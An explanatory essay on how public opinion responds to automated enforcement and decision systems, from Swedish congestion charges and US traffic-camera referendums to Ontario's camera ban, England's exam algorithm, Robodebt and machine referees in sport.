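In November 2012, two months before the camera-enforced charges began, researchers mailed a questionnaire to a random sample of adult residents. They sent a similar one to a new random sample in November 2013, so the survey is a repeated cross-section rather than a panel that follows the same people. *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing* (Hess and Börjesson, 2017) reports 1,582 replies to the first questionnaire and 1,426 to the second, response rates of 40% and 38%.

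The main question was how people would vote in a referendum on "the congestion charges and the related infrastructure package", with five possible answers, from "certainly no" to "certainly yes". The questionnaire also covered how often people paid or expected to pay the charges, how many cars they had, and how much they would pay to save 20 minutes on a journey. Respondents then rated statements on a seven-point scale, such as that taxes are too high or that motor traffic is a threat to nature. The researchers chose mostly statements that were not about congestion charges, so that the answers would reflect more settled views.

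Excluding the undecided, support rose from 33% to 50%. Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2014), in *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing*, used the two waves to separate the possible causes, each of which should leave a different trace:

- If the benefits or costs differed from what people had expected, their experience in 2013 should differ from the predictions in 2012.
- If the use of the revenue won people over, support for the charge should follow their opinion of the projects it pays for.
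- If related attitudes changed, for example towards the environment, equality, taxation or pricing in general, the ratings of the general statements should move.
- If people had reframed the charge, say from a tax to a green policy, their environmental views should become a better predictor of their vote.

Börjesson and colleagues concluded that the main cause was status quo bias, a preference for an arrangement because it already exists. Some of the other factors contributed a little, but none of the change came from benefits being larger than people had expected.

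Hess and Börjesson's analysis of the same survey found that general attitudes hardly changed. The average rating for the threat from motor traffic was 4.5 in both years, and the rating for speed cameras as a reasonable way to save lives rose only from 5.4 to 5.5, so ten months of living with road-charge cameras did little to improve opinion of speed cameras. The largest shift was in "taxes are too high", which fell from 4.5 to 4.2. Of the general attitudes, views on tax were also the strongest predictor of the vote, so this shift may explain a small part of the rise in support.

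Next, the researchers gave each respondent a score for how favourable they should be to the charge, given their attitudes and travel. Leaving out the random element, and concern for equality, whose weight was close to zero, the formula was:

score = 0.78 × environmental concern + 1.13 × tolerance of taxes + 0.41 × approval of pricing − 0.04 × frequency of payment

The model then estimates the cut-off scores that separate one answer from another. Using the same weights in the formula for both years did not make the model fit significantly worse, which counts against reframing, but using the same cut-offs did.

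| Boundary between two answers | Score in 2012 | Score in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly no / probably no | −1.49 | −2.09 |
| Probably no / undecided | −0.01 | −0.69 |
| Undecided / probably yes | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| Probably yes / certainly yes | 2.82 | 2.00 |

A resident with a score of 0.5 would typically have been undecided in 2012 but probably a "yes" in 2013, even with the same attitudes and number of payments. Residents at every score became more likely to say "yes", which Hess and Börjesson attribute to acceptance of the status quo.

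This result is compatible with Eliasson's account of Stockholm. After the charge began there, a referendum and the opposing parties' change of position gave people an opportunity to see it differently. In Gothenburg, the parties had agreed beforehand and the referendum had not yet been held, so there was less opportunity for reframing.

### When losses count double

Loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, may be one source of status quo bias. Suppose a toll costs a driver 10 kronor and saves time worth 12. The driver gains 2 kronor overall and should favour the toll. But if the driver counts losses double, the 10 kronor feels like a loss of 20 before the launch. The toll then seems to leave the driver 8 kronor worse off (12 − 20 = −8), so the driver opposes it.

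After the launch, the driver is used to the faster journey. Removing the toll would now save the driver 10 but lose time worth 12, which feels like losing 24. The balance is 10 − 24 = −14, so the driver opposes removing it. The toll, the journey and the value of the driver's time are the same as before, and only the starting point has changed.

If losses count double, a driver whose saved time is worth between 5 and 20 will oppose both introducing a toll of 10 and removing it. Some of these drivers are worse off with the toll. A driver whose saved time is worth 8 loses 2 on every trip, but removing the toll still feels like a loss of 6 (10 − 16 = −6). A vote to keep the charge is therefore poor evidence that the voter benefits from it. If the saved time is worth only 4, removal feels like a gain of 2 (10 − 8 = 2), and the driver still opposes the toll after it starts, as nearly half of Stockholm's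 frequent payers did in 2011.

The example fits ordinary drivers better than some other groups in the surveys. Residents without a car pay no toll and save no driving time, so they have no loss to count double, yet their support in Stockholm changed in the same way as everyone else's. Drivers who think the charge has no effect on traffic would expect to save money and lose nothing if it were abolished, but their support rose too. If status quo bias explains the change in these groups, it must involve something broader than their own time and money, such as a feeling that whoever wants a change should have to justify it.

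### What the remainder may contain

The Gothenburg researchers inferred status quo bias rather than observing it directly. They measured the other causes they could think of, removed their effects, and attributed most of the remaining change in opinion to status quo bias. That remainder would also include the effect of anything the questionnaire missed that made residents more favourable across the board.

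Several things could account for this. People may have been relieved that the charge was less trouble than they feared. Börjesson and colleagues allowed for costs that differed from expectations, but a questionnaire can only measure costs that people can report, and drivers in Stockholm had overlooked most of the trips they gave up. Some residents may have rationalised the charge, finding merits in it because they could not avoid it. The two samples may also have differed. In Hess and Börjesson's model, women were more concerned about the environment than men in 2012 and less concerned in 2013. A real reversal within a year is hard to believe, and about six in ten people who received each questionnaire never replied.

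Other evidence does suggest that having the system in place changed opinion. In 2011, Hamilton, Eliasson and colleagues asked residents of Stockholm, Helsinki and Lyon much the same questions (*Determinants of congestion pricing acceptability*, 2014). Support was 68% in Stockholm, which had charges, and 36% and 32% in the other two, which had only proposals. Most of that gap remained after the researchers allowed for differences in travel habits and political attitudes, and Stockholm's support before its trial had been close to that in the other cities. But a comparison of three cities cannot isolate one cause, and Stockholm had also held a referendum and made a deal over the revenue.

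The Stockholm referendum is a partial test of whether people simply prefer whatever is in place. The system was off on voting day, so such a preference should have lowered support for the charge, but the result was about the same as in the April survey. Voters may still have thought of the charge as the existing arrangement, since they had lived with it for seven months and the parties had promised to restore it if they voted "yes". Even so, the result fits better with the idea that people had learned something during the trial, or had grown used to the charge, than with a preference that changes whenever the system is turned on or off.

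Some studies questioned the same Gothenburg car owners repeatedly. Mistra Urban Futures' *Lessons learned from the implementation in Gothenburg* (2017) reports that attitudes became more positive both among people who changed how they travelled and among those who simply paid. According to *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Congestion Charges on Public Opinion*, however, paying more in charges made car owners less favourable, though expected benefits and fairness mattered more than the payments did. The two findings are compatible if the general rise in support was large enough to outweigh the effect of paying. But the second makes it hard to argue that people accept a charge simply through repeated contact with it, because the car owners with the most contact also paid the most.

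### A lost referendum and a higher price

Gothenburg held an advisory referendum in September 2014, more than a year and a half after the charge began. Börjesson and Kristoffersson's 2015 paper reports that 57% voted against the charge, while their later study, *The Swedish Congestion Charges* (2017), gives 55%. In a poll taken just afterwards, 51% said they supported it. The researchers suggest that undecided people may have leaned towards "no" when they had to choose, or that supporters are readier to answer polls. If supporters are readier to answer, the postal survey would be affected too, and its 50% figure for 2013 may be too high. This would create a false rise in support only if the imbalance had grown between the two waves.

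The council kept the charge anyway to protect funding for the rail tunnel, as Transport & Environment's *Rail tunnel financing saves congestion charge in Gothenburg* explains. The survival of Gothenburg's system is therefore weak evidence that residents had accepted it. Support had risen a long way from its low point before the launch, but not far enough to win a vote.

Both cities later raised the price, and support fell. Gothenburg increased its peak charge by 22% in January 2015 to raise revenue, and support was still declining two years later. In January 2016, Stockholm raised its peak charge from about €2 to €3.50 and extended the system to the Essinge bypass, until then the only free route between the north and south of the city. Börjesson (2018) reports in *Long-Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* that support in Stockholm dropped from over 70% in 2013 to 60% in 2016, the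 first fall since the launch. The media hardly covered the revision, so hostile headlines cannot have caused the drop.

Börjesson offers several possible reasons but does not separate their effects. The increase was steep, and except on parts of the bypass, drivers could not have noticed shorter travel times. Politicians had committed the extra revenue to metro lines whose benefits were officially estimated at less than a third of their cost. People may also have concluded that once a charge exists, the authorities can raise it as they please.

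Over the same period, support for charging drivers on the bypass rose from 47% to 53%. Status quo bias could explain that rise, since the bypass charge had gone from a proposal to an existing arrangement. It cannot explain why overall support fell, because the higher price was also an existing arrangement by the 2016 survey. Stockholm's residents had lived with the cameras for ten years, but some still withdrew their support for the charge when the city changed its terms.

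## When voters and governments removed automated systems

Gothenburg's council kept its road charge after losing an advisory referendum. In American cities, voters have nearly always rejected traffic cameras when given the chance, and cities including Houston, Cleveland and Tucson then switched them off. These results were hard to predict from polls. Claims Journal's *Poll Says 2 Out of 3 Texans Back Red Light Cameras* (2005) cites a 2002 survey by the federal road-safety agency in which 75% of drivers supported red-light cameras. Yet Autoblog's *Voters overwhelmingly reject traffic cameras election day* (2014) reported that by November 2014 voters had rejected cameras in 31 of 34 referendums.

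### Forty-six votes on traffic cameras

TheNewspaper.com, a website opposed to traffic cameras, counts 46 public votes on them between March 1991 and November 2025 in its *List of Public Votes Against Red Light Cameras and Speed Cameras* (2025). Voters decided against cameras in 42. On November 3, 2026, 61% of Arizona's voters approved Proposition 319, a statewide limit on cameras, according to ABC15's *Arizona voters will decide the future of photo enforcement cameras* (2026). That result brings the total to 43 of 47, not counting any other votes in 2026. The current list has 35 votes up to November 2014 and Autoblog counted 34, but in both counts voters sided with cameras three times.

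The site's figures closely match other reports where those exist. It puts the vote against cameras at 52.8% in Houston, 72.8% in Anaheim, California, and 70.7% in Mukilteo, Washington. Safety+Health's *Cities vote on red-light camera enforcement* gives county results of 52.8%, 72.9% and 70.1%. For Cleveland, the site has 77.5% and Claims Journal (2014) has "more than 77 percent". The site's 65.9% for Tucson in 2015 matches the two-to-one result in the Arizona Daily Star. These checks cannot reveal votes that cameras won and the site left out, but there would have to be 38 of them to equal the number of votes they lost.

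Many of the defeats were also heavy. At least two-thirds of voters opposed the cameras in 21 of the 42, and opposition was below 55% in only nine. A polling error of a few points could explain Houston's result but not Cleveland's.

Cleveland's measure allowed the city to enforce a camera violation only if a police officer wrote the ticket, so a camera alone could no longer trigger a penalty. The city said that posting officers at the camera sites would cost too much, and it stopped using the cameras. Opponents had also complained that the city, rather than a court, handled appeals. People who voted for the measure may have wanted a human decision, a fairer appeal, or simply an end to the cameras.

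### Houston before and after its referendum

Houston installed its first red-light cameras in 2006. A private company, American Traffic Solutions, supplied 70 of them, sent out the notices and collected the fines. The cameras brought in more than $44 million from 2007 onwards, according to The Box Houston's *Houston voters put the brakes on the city's 70 red-light cameras*. Nearly all the city council supported the cameras. Three brothers campaigning as Citizens Against Red Light Cameras gathered more than 20,000 signatures and forced a referendum, and on November 2, 2010, 52.8% voted against keeping the cameras.

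Houston turned off its red-light cameras, but a federal judge found the referendum invalid because it had come too late. City law gave opponents 30 days to petition against a new ordinance, and the camera ordinance was years old, according to Ballotpedia's *Houston Red Light Camera Ban Question (November 2010)*. The cameras came back on and stayed on until Mayor Annise Parker ordered them off in summer 2011, according to CityLab's *The War on Red-Light Cameras* (2011).

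Two polls, one on each side of the vote, found majorities for the cameras.

| Date | Who answered | In favour of the cameras |
|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | 500 likely voters, for the pro-camera campaign | 65% |
| November 2010 | Voters in the referendum | 47.2% |
| February to March 2011 | 300 drivers, for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety | 57% |

*Some Prop 3 action*, a post on the Houston politics blog Off the Kuff, reports the first poll. IIHS's *Most drivers favor red light cameras* (2011) reports the last, along with the institute's 14-city survey. Neither side had run an advertisement by March 2010, so the campaign could account for some of the 18-point gap between the first poll and the vote. The campaign is a weaker explanation for the ten-point gap between the vote and the last poll, which again found majority support for the cameras a few months after Houston rejected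 them. That gap is larger than the poll's six-point margin of error.

### Turnout, strength of feeling and wording

The institute suggested that the people who voted did not represent the majority of drivers. For turnout alone to explain the result, opponents would have had to be about one and a half times as likely to vote as supporters. For example, if 570 of 1,000 drivers favoured the cameras and 430 opposed them, and 40% of the supporters and 60% of the opponents voted, the cameras would lose by 258 to 228, or 53% to 47%. With some drivers undecided, the difference in turnout would have to be larger. Such a difference seems unlikely in a midterm election, when most people vote because of other issues or races.

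Two smaller elections, both in Texas, are also evidence against the theory that low turnout hurts cameras, though two cases prove little. In May 2016 the Houston suburb of Jersey Village voted 675 to 366 to keep its cameras. Fewer people voted against them than the 439 who had signed the petition for a ban, as TheNewspaper.com noted in *Texas Town Saves Red Light Camera Contract*. A year earlier in Arlington, turnout broke the record for a municipal election and 60% voted against the cameras, according to the same site's *Arlington, Texas Voters Dump Cameras And Pro-Camera Mayor*.

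Strong feeling can explain who collected the signatures in Houston, but not why the cameras lost the vote. In *Attitudes toward red light camera enforcement in cities with camera programs*, McCartt and Eichelberger (2012) reported that 28% of drivers there strongly opposed the cameras, an unusually high share, while 45% strongly supported them. If only people with strong views had voted, the cameras would have won with about 62% of the vote.

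People may express more support to an interviewer than they do in the voting booth. The institute conducted its survey by telephone, and it is awkward to tell a stranger that you oppose a safety measure. New Zealand's parallel surveys showed that telephone interviews can raise reported approval of cameras on some but not all questions. Support for Gothenburg's road charge was also six to eight points higher in a poll than in the referendum just before it. A similar difference would account for most of the gap in Houston.

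The pro-camera campaign also tested whether the device's name affected support. Support was 64% among the half of respondents asked about "red light cameras" and 66% among the half asked about "intersection safety cameras", according to figures the campaign gave to Off the Kuff. With about 250 people in each half, chance alone could produce a gap of around eight points, so the test rules out only a large effect. It also changed only the name, and adding a condition to the question can matter more. Another national poll in 2002 found 83% support for cameras "in cities with a red light running problem", eight points above the federal survey of the same year. The Houston ballot described the cameras as a way to enforce traffic-safety laws, so its wording is very unlikely to have put voters off.

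### Which places get a vote

Referendums on cameras are rare. In the spring of 2005 more than 110 American communities used red-light cameras, but TheNewspaper.com lists only three votes before then. The places that hold votes are also not a random sample, because somebody usually has to be angry enough to organise one, and that is unlikely in a city where people are content with the cameras.

Support also varies from city to city. Among the 14 cities in the institute's survey, all of which still had their cameras, it ranged from 48% in Long Beach, California, to 78% in Washington, D.C. If votes ran ten points below polls, as in Houston, Long Beach would have voted 62% against its cameras, while Washington would have kept its own comfortably. If polls modestly overstate support and votes tend to be held in cities where support is low, cameras could therefore suffer a long run of defeats even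 if most Americans living with them support them. These two factors would still not easily explain results like Cleveland's.

Proposition 319 offers an unusual chance to test this because it requires votes without a petition. It bars new camera systems after 2026, and every local government that already has one must win voter approval at its next regular general election and again every ten years (Arizona Secretary of State, 2026). Mesa, Tempe and Phoenix are among the cities affected, and the votes will probably take place in November 2027 (Focal News, *Arizona Voters Approve Prop 319, Forcing Local Ballot Fights Over Traffic Cameras*, 2026). If cameras survive in several of these cities, past petitions have probably come from places more hostile to cameras, but if they lose nearly everywhere, polls have probably overstated support. A defeat in Phoenix would be particularly informative because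 support there was 74% in the institute's 2011 survey, among the highest of the cities surveyed.

Even these votes will leave out places that gave up on cameras beforehand. Eleven years after Tucson's voters banned the cameras, its council had until the end of 2026 to sign a contract for new ones. It declined, citing low public support (Cree, 2026, *Tucson City Council votes down potential return of speed cameras*).

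Four places on TheNewspaper.com's list have voted more than once on nearly the same issue, which gives a rough idea of how opinion changes after a first rejection.

| Place | Against cameras, first vote | Against cameras, later votes |
|---|---|---|
| Garfield Heights, Ohio | 50.5% (2010) | 53.8% (2011), 56.0% (2024) |
| South Euclid, Ohio | 54.7% (2011) | 58.1% (2025) |
| Monroe, Washington | 68.0% (2011) | 70.4% (2012) |
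| Merrionette Park, Illinois | 86.4% (2015) | 69.5% (2017) |

Opposition grew in three of the four, and voters did not switch to supporting cameras in any of them. South Euclid's ban had been in force for 14 years when officials tried to lift it, so a preference for the existing arrangement would have favoured the ban. This fits the Swedish evidence of status quo bias, although the shifts are small and the electorates were different each time. But the same preference should have protected Houston's cameras, which had been running for four years when voters removed them.

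### Suspicion about money

Opponents of cameras constantly bring up revenue. Michael Kubosh, one of the three brothers in Houston, called the cameras "a money-grabbing scheme". The Arizona Legislature (2026) wrote into its measure that law enforcement should not exist to raise revenue for governments, and that private firms should not carry it out for profit.

Ordinary opponents mention money less often. In its 14 cities, the institute asked drivers who opposed cameras to explain why in their own words. Twenty-six per cent said that cameras are about money rather than safety, and the same share said that cameras make mistakes. A further 17% mentioned privacy. Since a little over a quarter of drivers opposed cameras, only about 7% of all the drivers surveyed opposed them and gave money as a reason. As Northern Ireland's surveys showed, people can suspect that cameras are meant to raise money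 and still support them.

Houston's voters approved new drainage fees in the same election (Houston Press, 2010), so they did not object to every new charge. A drainage fee openly pays for drainage, but people may doubt the purpose of a fine that is presented as a safety measure. Those doubts would be reasonable if the cameras did not make the roads safer, and studies of Houston disagree on whether they did. Loftis, Ksiazkiewicz and Stein, in *Report on the Effects of Houston-area Red Light Monitoring Cameras*, estimated that a single camera cut collisions at its intersection by almost 30%. But a driver who brakes hard to avoid a ticket may be hit from behind, even while avoiding a collision with crossing traffic. Gallagher and Fisher (2020), in *Criminal Deterrence when There Are Offsetting Risks*, used the cameras' removal as an experiment, with 12 years of police accident data. They found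 that the cameras had changed the mix of accidents, but found no evidence that they had reduced the total number of accidents or injuries.

In November 2026, voters in League City, Texas, decided against keeping 55 AI-powered cameras that record passing number plates in a database for police to search. *Voters in Texas city rejects Flock cameras* (Percival, 2026) reports unofficial results of 25,436 votes to 21,673, or 54% against. The cameras issue no fines and produce leads for investigators rather than binding decisions, so they are a borderline case of automated authority. Critics objected to the privacy risks, and several Texas police departments had investigated or arrested officers over alleged misuse of the data. In 2012, 77.2% of the city's voters opposed red-light cameras. The lower opposition in 2026 might suggest that fines make a camera less popular, but the votes were 14 years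 apart and concerned different technologies.

Some opponents of the cameras object to the use of machines itself. One argument in Arizona's official voter pamphlet, *Proposition 319* (Arizona Secretary of State, 2026), contrasts officers who exercise judgement with "unaccountable machines". Giving the revenue to schools or proving that the cameras are accurate would not win over voters who hold this view.

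### Ontario's ban

Ontario's government removed speed cameras without a referendum. In March 2025, a survey by the motoring club CAA South Central Ontario found that 73% of drivers supported them. Premier Doug Ford then spent months attacking the cameras as a "tax grab", and the province banned them from November 14, 2025.

By the time the ban was under debate, support depended heavily on the question asked. Valentin's *Ontario* (2025) reports an automated telephone poll of 800 people in mid-October in which 49% disapproved of the ban and 34% approved. Asked to choose between the two sides' arguments, 54% agreed with mayors and police that cameras improve safety, and 36% agreed with Ford that they are a cash grab. Nearly two-thirds would have supported cameras limited to school zones. When the polling company Abacus Data asked people to choose between measures, 50% preferred traffic calming,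 such as speed bumps, and 33% preferred cameras.

These results are consistent, because a driver can support cameras, prefer speed bumps, and think that a complete ban goes too far. But the 73% in March included many people whose support was conditional or mild, and it poorly predicted how many would defend the cameras once a popular premier had turned against them.

Opinion did not noticeably move towards the ban in its first weeks. Angus Reid Institute's *Need for speed?* (2025) surveyed 853 Ontarians online between November 26 and December 1. Forty-nine per cent called the ban the wrong move and 38% the right one. Approval was four points higher than in October, but sampling error could account for that, and the question and method had changed. The ban had also been in force for only about two weeks, so a fair test of whether Ontarians get used to roads without cameras would repeat the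 same question much later.

Party loyalty predicted people's answers far better than any general preference for the existing arrangement. Sixty per cent of those who had voted for Ford's Progressive Conservatives called the ban right, compared with 21% of Liberal voters and 23% of New Democrats. Ontario's governing party made the cameras a partisan issue, although most drivers had supported them. In Stockholm, by contrast, the parties that had fought the road charge came to accept it, and the argument faded.

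Many people still wanted speeding controlled in other ways. When Angus Reid asked what should take priority if cameras were restricted or banned, 53% chose traffic calming, 47% chose more police enforcement, and only 16% chose lower speed limits. Half of the Progressive Conservative voters chose more police enforcement. Some of them presumably accept a speeding ticket from an officer but resent one from a camera, although Angus Reid did not ask them to compare the two in this question.

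The City of Toronto's *Supplemental Report on the Safety Impacts of the Cancellation* (2026) compares speeds at 104 former camera sites before and after the ban. The speed that 85% of vehicles stayed at or below rose by an average of 4.8 km/h. The share of vehicles at least 11 km/h over the limit quadrupled, and the increase was largest on the slowest streets.

| Speed limit | Sites | At least 11 km/h over, with cameras | At least 11 km/h over, after removal |
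|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 13 | 4.8% | 19.3% |
| 40 km/h | 53 | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| 50 km/h or more | 38 | 1.6% | 7.8% |
| All | 104 | 2.0% | 8.1% |

The "before" speeds came from the cameras and the "after" speeds from three-day studies, but the city compared the two methods at sites where cameras were still running and found a difference of less than 1 km/h. The effect on deaths is unknown. Toronto had 25 fatal collisions in the six months from December 2025, compared with 16 to 25 in the same months of each of the previous four years. Only two of the 25 happened within 100 metres of a former camera site.

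Toronto began using speed cameras in 2020. Some drivers who had passed them for years sped up once the cameras were gone, so they seem to have obeyed the limit more because they feared a ticket than because they had come to respect it.

### Wrecked cameras in France

Vandals had been cutting down Ontario's speed cameras before the province banned them. Attacks on cameras in France were much more widespread. In July 2018 the government lowered the speed limit on many two-way rural roads from 90 to 80 km/h. The yellow vest protests began that November, at first over fuel taxes, and protesters burned, smashed or painted over speed cameras across the country. In January 2019 the interior minister, Christophe Castaner, said that attacks had put almost 60% of the fixed cameras out of action.

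That figure measures damage to equipment and is weak evidence of how many French people opposed the cameras. France had roughly 3,000 fixed cameras, so 60% is fewer than 2,000, and a few thousand determined people could have disabled them all. The attacks resemble Houston's petition more than its vote, since they show that a minority felt strongly. It is also hard to separate anger at the cameras from anger at the new limit, the fuel tax or the government, because an unattended roadside camera is an easy target for people angry about any of these.

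France repaired and replaced its cameras, some with taller models that are harder to reach. As in Gothenburg, the system's survival is weak evidence that the public accepted it.

### Automated decisions withdrawn after they failed

Traffic cameras mostly work as their operators intend, even where voters reject them. Governments in England, Australia and the Netherlands, by contrast, dropped automated methods because the methods had treated many people wrongly.

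In 2020 the pandemic prevented pupils in England from sitting their exams. Teachers submitted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. The exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to predict a spread of grades for each school, based largely on its results in earlier years, and assigned those grades in rank order. If nobody at a school had recently earned the top grade in a subject, even an excellent pupil there might not get it. The algorithm lowered nearly 40% of teachers' A-level grades. Pupils protested, and four days after the results came out the government dropped the method and let each pupil keep the higher of the two grades.

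Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from the mid-2010s, checked for welfare overpayments. It took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly across 26 fortnights. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and correctly claimed benefits in the second half, the scheme treated them as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, even when they were out of work, and calculated a debt they did not owe. They then had to prove the debt was wrong, often with payslips that were several years old. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful, and in 2020 it promised refunds of about A$720 million.

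In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud. From 2013 it used a model to give applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Amnesty International found in 2021 that the officials received no explanation for a high score. Officials made the harm much worse by often demanding a whole year's benefit back over a small error. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

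A claimant in Australia could not check the calculation as easily as a driver can check a speed-limit sign, and many people learned how the scheme worked only after lawyers and journalists had examined it. People had no reason to object less just because time had passed. If anything, the faults in the debts became better known as more people challenged them.

It is harder to tell how far these failures turned the public against automated decisions in general, because courts, inquiries and protests ended the systems, and none of those measures public opinion. The Dutch voted two months after their cabinet fell, and the party of the prime minister who had resigned came first again. But they were voting on many issues in the middle of a pandemic, so the result is little evidence of their views on risk models. The English protests are also ambiguous, because dropping the algorithm raised many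 pupils' grades and lowered none. Pupils who demanded that teachers decide their grades instead of a computer may have cared mostly about getting into university.

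## Opinion on machine referees and driverless cars

England's exam algorithm and the Dutch fraud model operated out of public view, and outsiders had to expose their faults. In professional sport, spectators see a machine's ruling take effect and can often judge it for themselves from a replay. The stakes are lower, but a computer's line call is still a form of automated authority because players must abide by it. Opinion of these systems differs sharply between sports, and people have not always come to like them more with experience.

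### Measuring a ball and judging a foul

In tennis, cameras track the ball and software calculates whether it landed in or out. From 2006, big tournaments let players use this system to challenge a limited number of line judges' calls. Many tournaments, including Wimbledon since 2025, now use the system instead of line judges for every line call.

Major League Baseball (MLB) adopted its Automated Ball-Strike System for the 2026 season. If a batter does not swing, the pitch is a strike if it crosses an imaginary box called the strike zone and a ball if it misses. A human umpire still makes each call, but the batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge it immediately by tapping his head. The scoreboard then shows the pitch's location as measured by 12 cameras. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only if the umpire was right, according to Michigan Public's *MLB will allow players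 to challenge balls and strikes starting in 2026* (2025).

People had to define the strike zone before a machine could measure it. According to Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard* (2026), the zone is 17 inches wide and runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height, or from about 19 to about 38.5 inches above the ground for a six-foot batter. The league had lowered the zone during trials because players found it taller than they expected.

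Football uses both measurement and human judgement. Goal-line technology shows the referee almost instantly whether the whole ball has crossed the line. The video assistant referee (VAR) is a person who works with other officials at screens, checking goals, penalties, straight red cards and cases of mistaken identity. They advise the referee on the pitch, who makes the final decision. Whether a tackle was a foul is a matter of judgement, even with extra camera angles. VAR is therefore not strictly automated authority, but it is a useful comparison.

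| System | Who rules first | Can players contest the ruling? | Whose mistakes spectators mostly see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis with challenges | Line judge | Yes, a limited number of times | The line judge's |
| Tennis with live electronic calls | Machine | No | The machine's, if they are obvious |
| Baseball, 2026 | Umpire | Yes, until two challenges fail | The umpire's |
| Football, goal line | Machine | No | Very few |
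| Football, VAR | Referee | No, officials start the checks | The referee's and the video officials' |

There is little survey evidence on tennis. In YouGov's *While the VAR chief scored the system a 7/10 recently*, a February 2020 survey, regular viewers of English football rated video officiating in tennis, cricket and rugby overwhelmingly favourably. That result is dated, and it comes from football fans rating other sports when most tennis tournaments still had line judges.

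When tournaments removed line judges, players also lost the ability to challenge calls. At Wimbledon in 2025, an operator mistakenly switched off the tracking on part of a court, and the system missed three calls in one game. One was a shot by Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova's opponent that had clearly landed long. The umpire had the point replayed, and Pavlyuchenkova lost the game. Under the old system, she could have challenged the call.

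### Baseball's first season of challenges

American baseball fans seemed to be becoming less supportive of automated calls before the system arrived. The table combines results from the Seton Hall Sports Poll's *Major League Baseball Popularity Grows for the New Season* (2025) and *Strong Support for World Baseball Classic and 2026 MLB Season* (2026).

| Survey | Question | MLB fans in favour | All Americans in favour |
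|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Agree with an electronic zone deciding all pitch calls | 52% | 37% |
| 2024 | Much the same | 48% | 37% |
| March 2025 | Would like to see ABS in the regular season | 47% | 34% |
| October 2025 | Looking forward to ABS in 2026 | 45% | 28% |
| March 2026 | Much the same | 42% | 22% |

The pollsters concluded that support was waning, but they had changed the question twice. People can be content to have a system without looking forward to it, especially if they never watch baseball. Talker Research found that 38% of Americans supported the system in 2026, while only 22% told Seton Hall they were looking forward to it. The wording hardly changed between Seton Hall's last two surveys. The three-point fall among fans between those surveys could easily be chance, but the six-point fall among all Americans is probably real. The final survey ended 16 days before the season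 began, so the series can't yet show whether exposure to the system changed fans' minds.

Players had more experience, because the league had been testing the system in the minor leagues since 2021, including some tests of full automation, in which the machine called every pitch. Michigan Public reports an internal league poll of players and field staff in Triple-A, the highest minor league, in which 54% preferred the challenge system, 38% preferred human umpires alone and only 8% preferred full automation. The league had an interest in the result, and it asked people which system they preferred, not which ones they would accept. Even so, trying full automation had not made it popular.

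Before adoption, major-league players were wary as well. The Athletic polled 134 of them and found that 63.4% did not want robot umpires calling balls and strikes, while 17.2% did, according to BroBible's *A Shocking Amount Of MLB Players Say They Don't Want Robot Umpires*. Some opponents may have been picturing full automation. Tayler Saucedo, a relief pitcher, said he had always been against the system until he experienced it in 2025, and he thought it made umpires better. The New York Yankees' manager, Aaron Boone, had been "pretty staunch against it" but liked it a little more by April 2026, according to theScore's *The Tigers, led by catcher Dillon Dingler, have been baseball's best*.

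Players won 54% of their challenges over the 2026 regular season, according to The Canadian Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut season* (2026). Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026) covers 4,452 challenges through mid-June. Catchers, who have the best view of the pitch, won 59.4% of theirs, compared with 47.4% for batters and 34.8% for pitchers.

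The 54% success rate applies only to the calls that players challenged. Three weeks into the season, these made up 2.6% of ball-and-strike calls, according to CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors*, so the machine was overturning about 1.4% of all such calls. But the overturned calls are the ones the crowd sees on the scoreboard. In one early game, players challenged the umpire C.B. Bucknor eight times and won six, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported, and the manager Rob Thomson said he felt bad for umpires who were embarrassed in this way.

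Baseball's format therefore makes the machine look good. Spectators see it correct the umpire's mistakes several times a game, while any tracking error would be hard to notice because the picture on the scoreboard comes from the same cameras. Passan (2026) reports in *MLB 2026* that crowds reacted well in the first week, and CBS Sports found that the challenges had become routine within three weeks. These are journalists' impressions of people who had bought tickets. Teams also challenged more often in the playoffs than in the regular season, according to the Associated Press' *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026), but this behaviour is weak evidence of acceptance, since even a manager who hated the system would want to win a challenge.

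### Seven seasons of VAR

The Premier League, England's top football division, introduced the video assistant referee (VAR) in 2019. Halfway through that season, 60% of regular viewers told YouGov it was working badly. The share fell to 51% in September 2020, according to Sky Sports' *VAR* (2020). YouGov found 49% in October 2023 and 59% in 2024, and its *59% of fans believe VAR has worked badly in the Prem* reports the same share in May 2026. The latest survey covered only 434 viewers, so its margin of error is nearly five points, but there is no sign of lasting improvement.

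The best result in the series came in the same autumn as one of VAR's most notorious errors, when a mix-up between officials wrongly denied Liverpool a goal. That is some evidence against YouGov's plausible suggestion that opinion may follow the latest controversy.

Better decisions did not win viewers over either. The league counted 82% of refereeing decisions as correct before VAR and 96% since, according to Associated Press' *Video reviews have changed the face of European soccer* (2024). The league was assessing its own work, but the gain is large enough that decisions probably improved even if the count was somewhat generous. In early 2020, 67% of viewers said VAR had made matches less enjoyable, and in 2026, 72% did.

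Even so, few viewers want VAR gone. YouGov found that 15% wanted to scrap it in 2020 and 18% in 2026, a difference that could be chance. In both years, around seven in ten wanted to keep it with changes. Manchester Metropolitan University's *Premier League fans want VAR to stay* (2022) describes a study in which many fans came to accept VAR after first opposing it. YouGov's figures suggest that most viewers have accepted some version of VAR since its first season but have disliked how it works.

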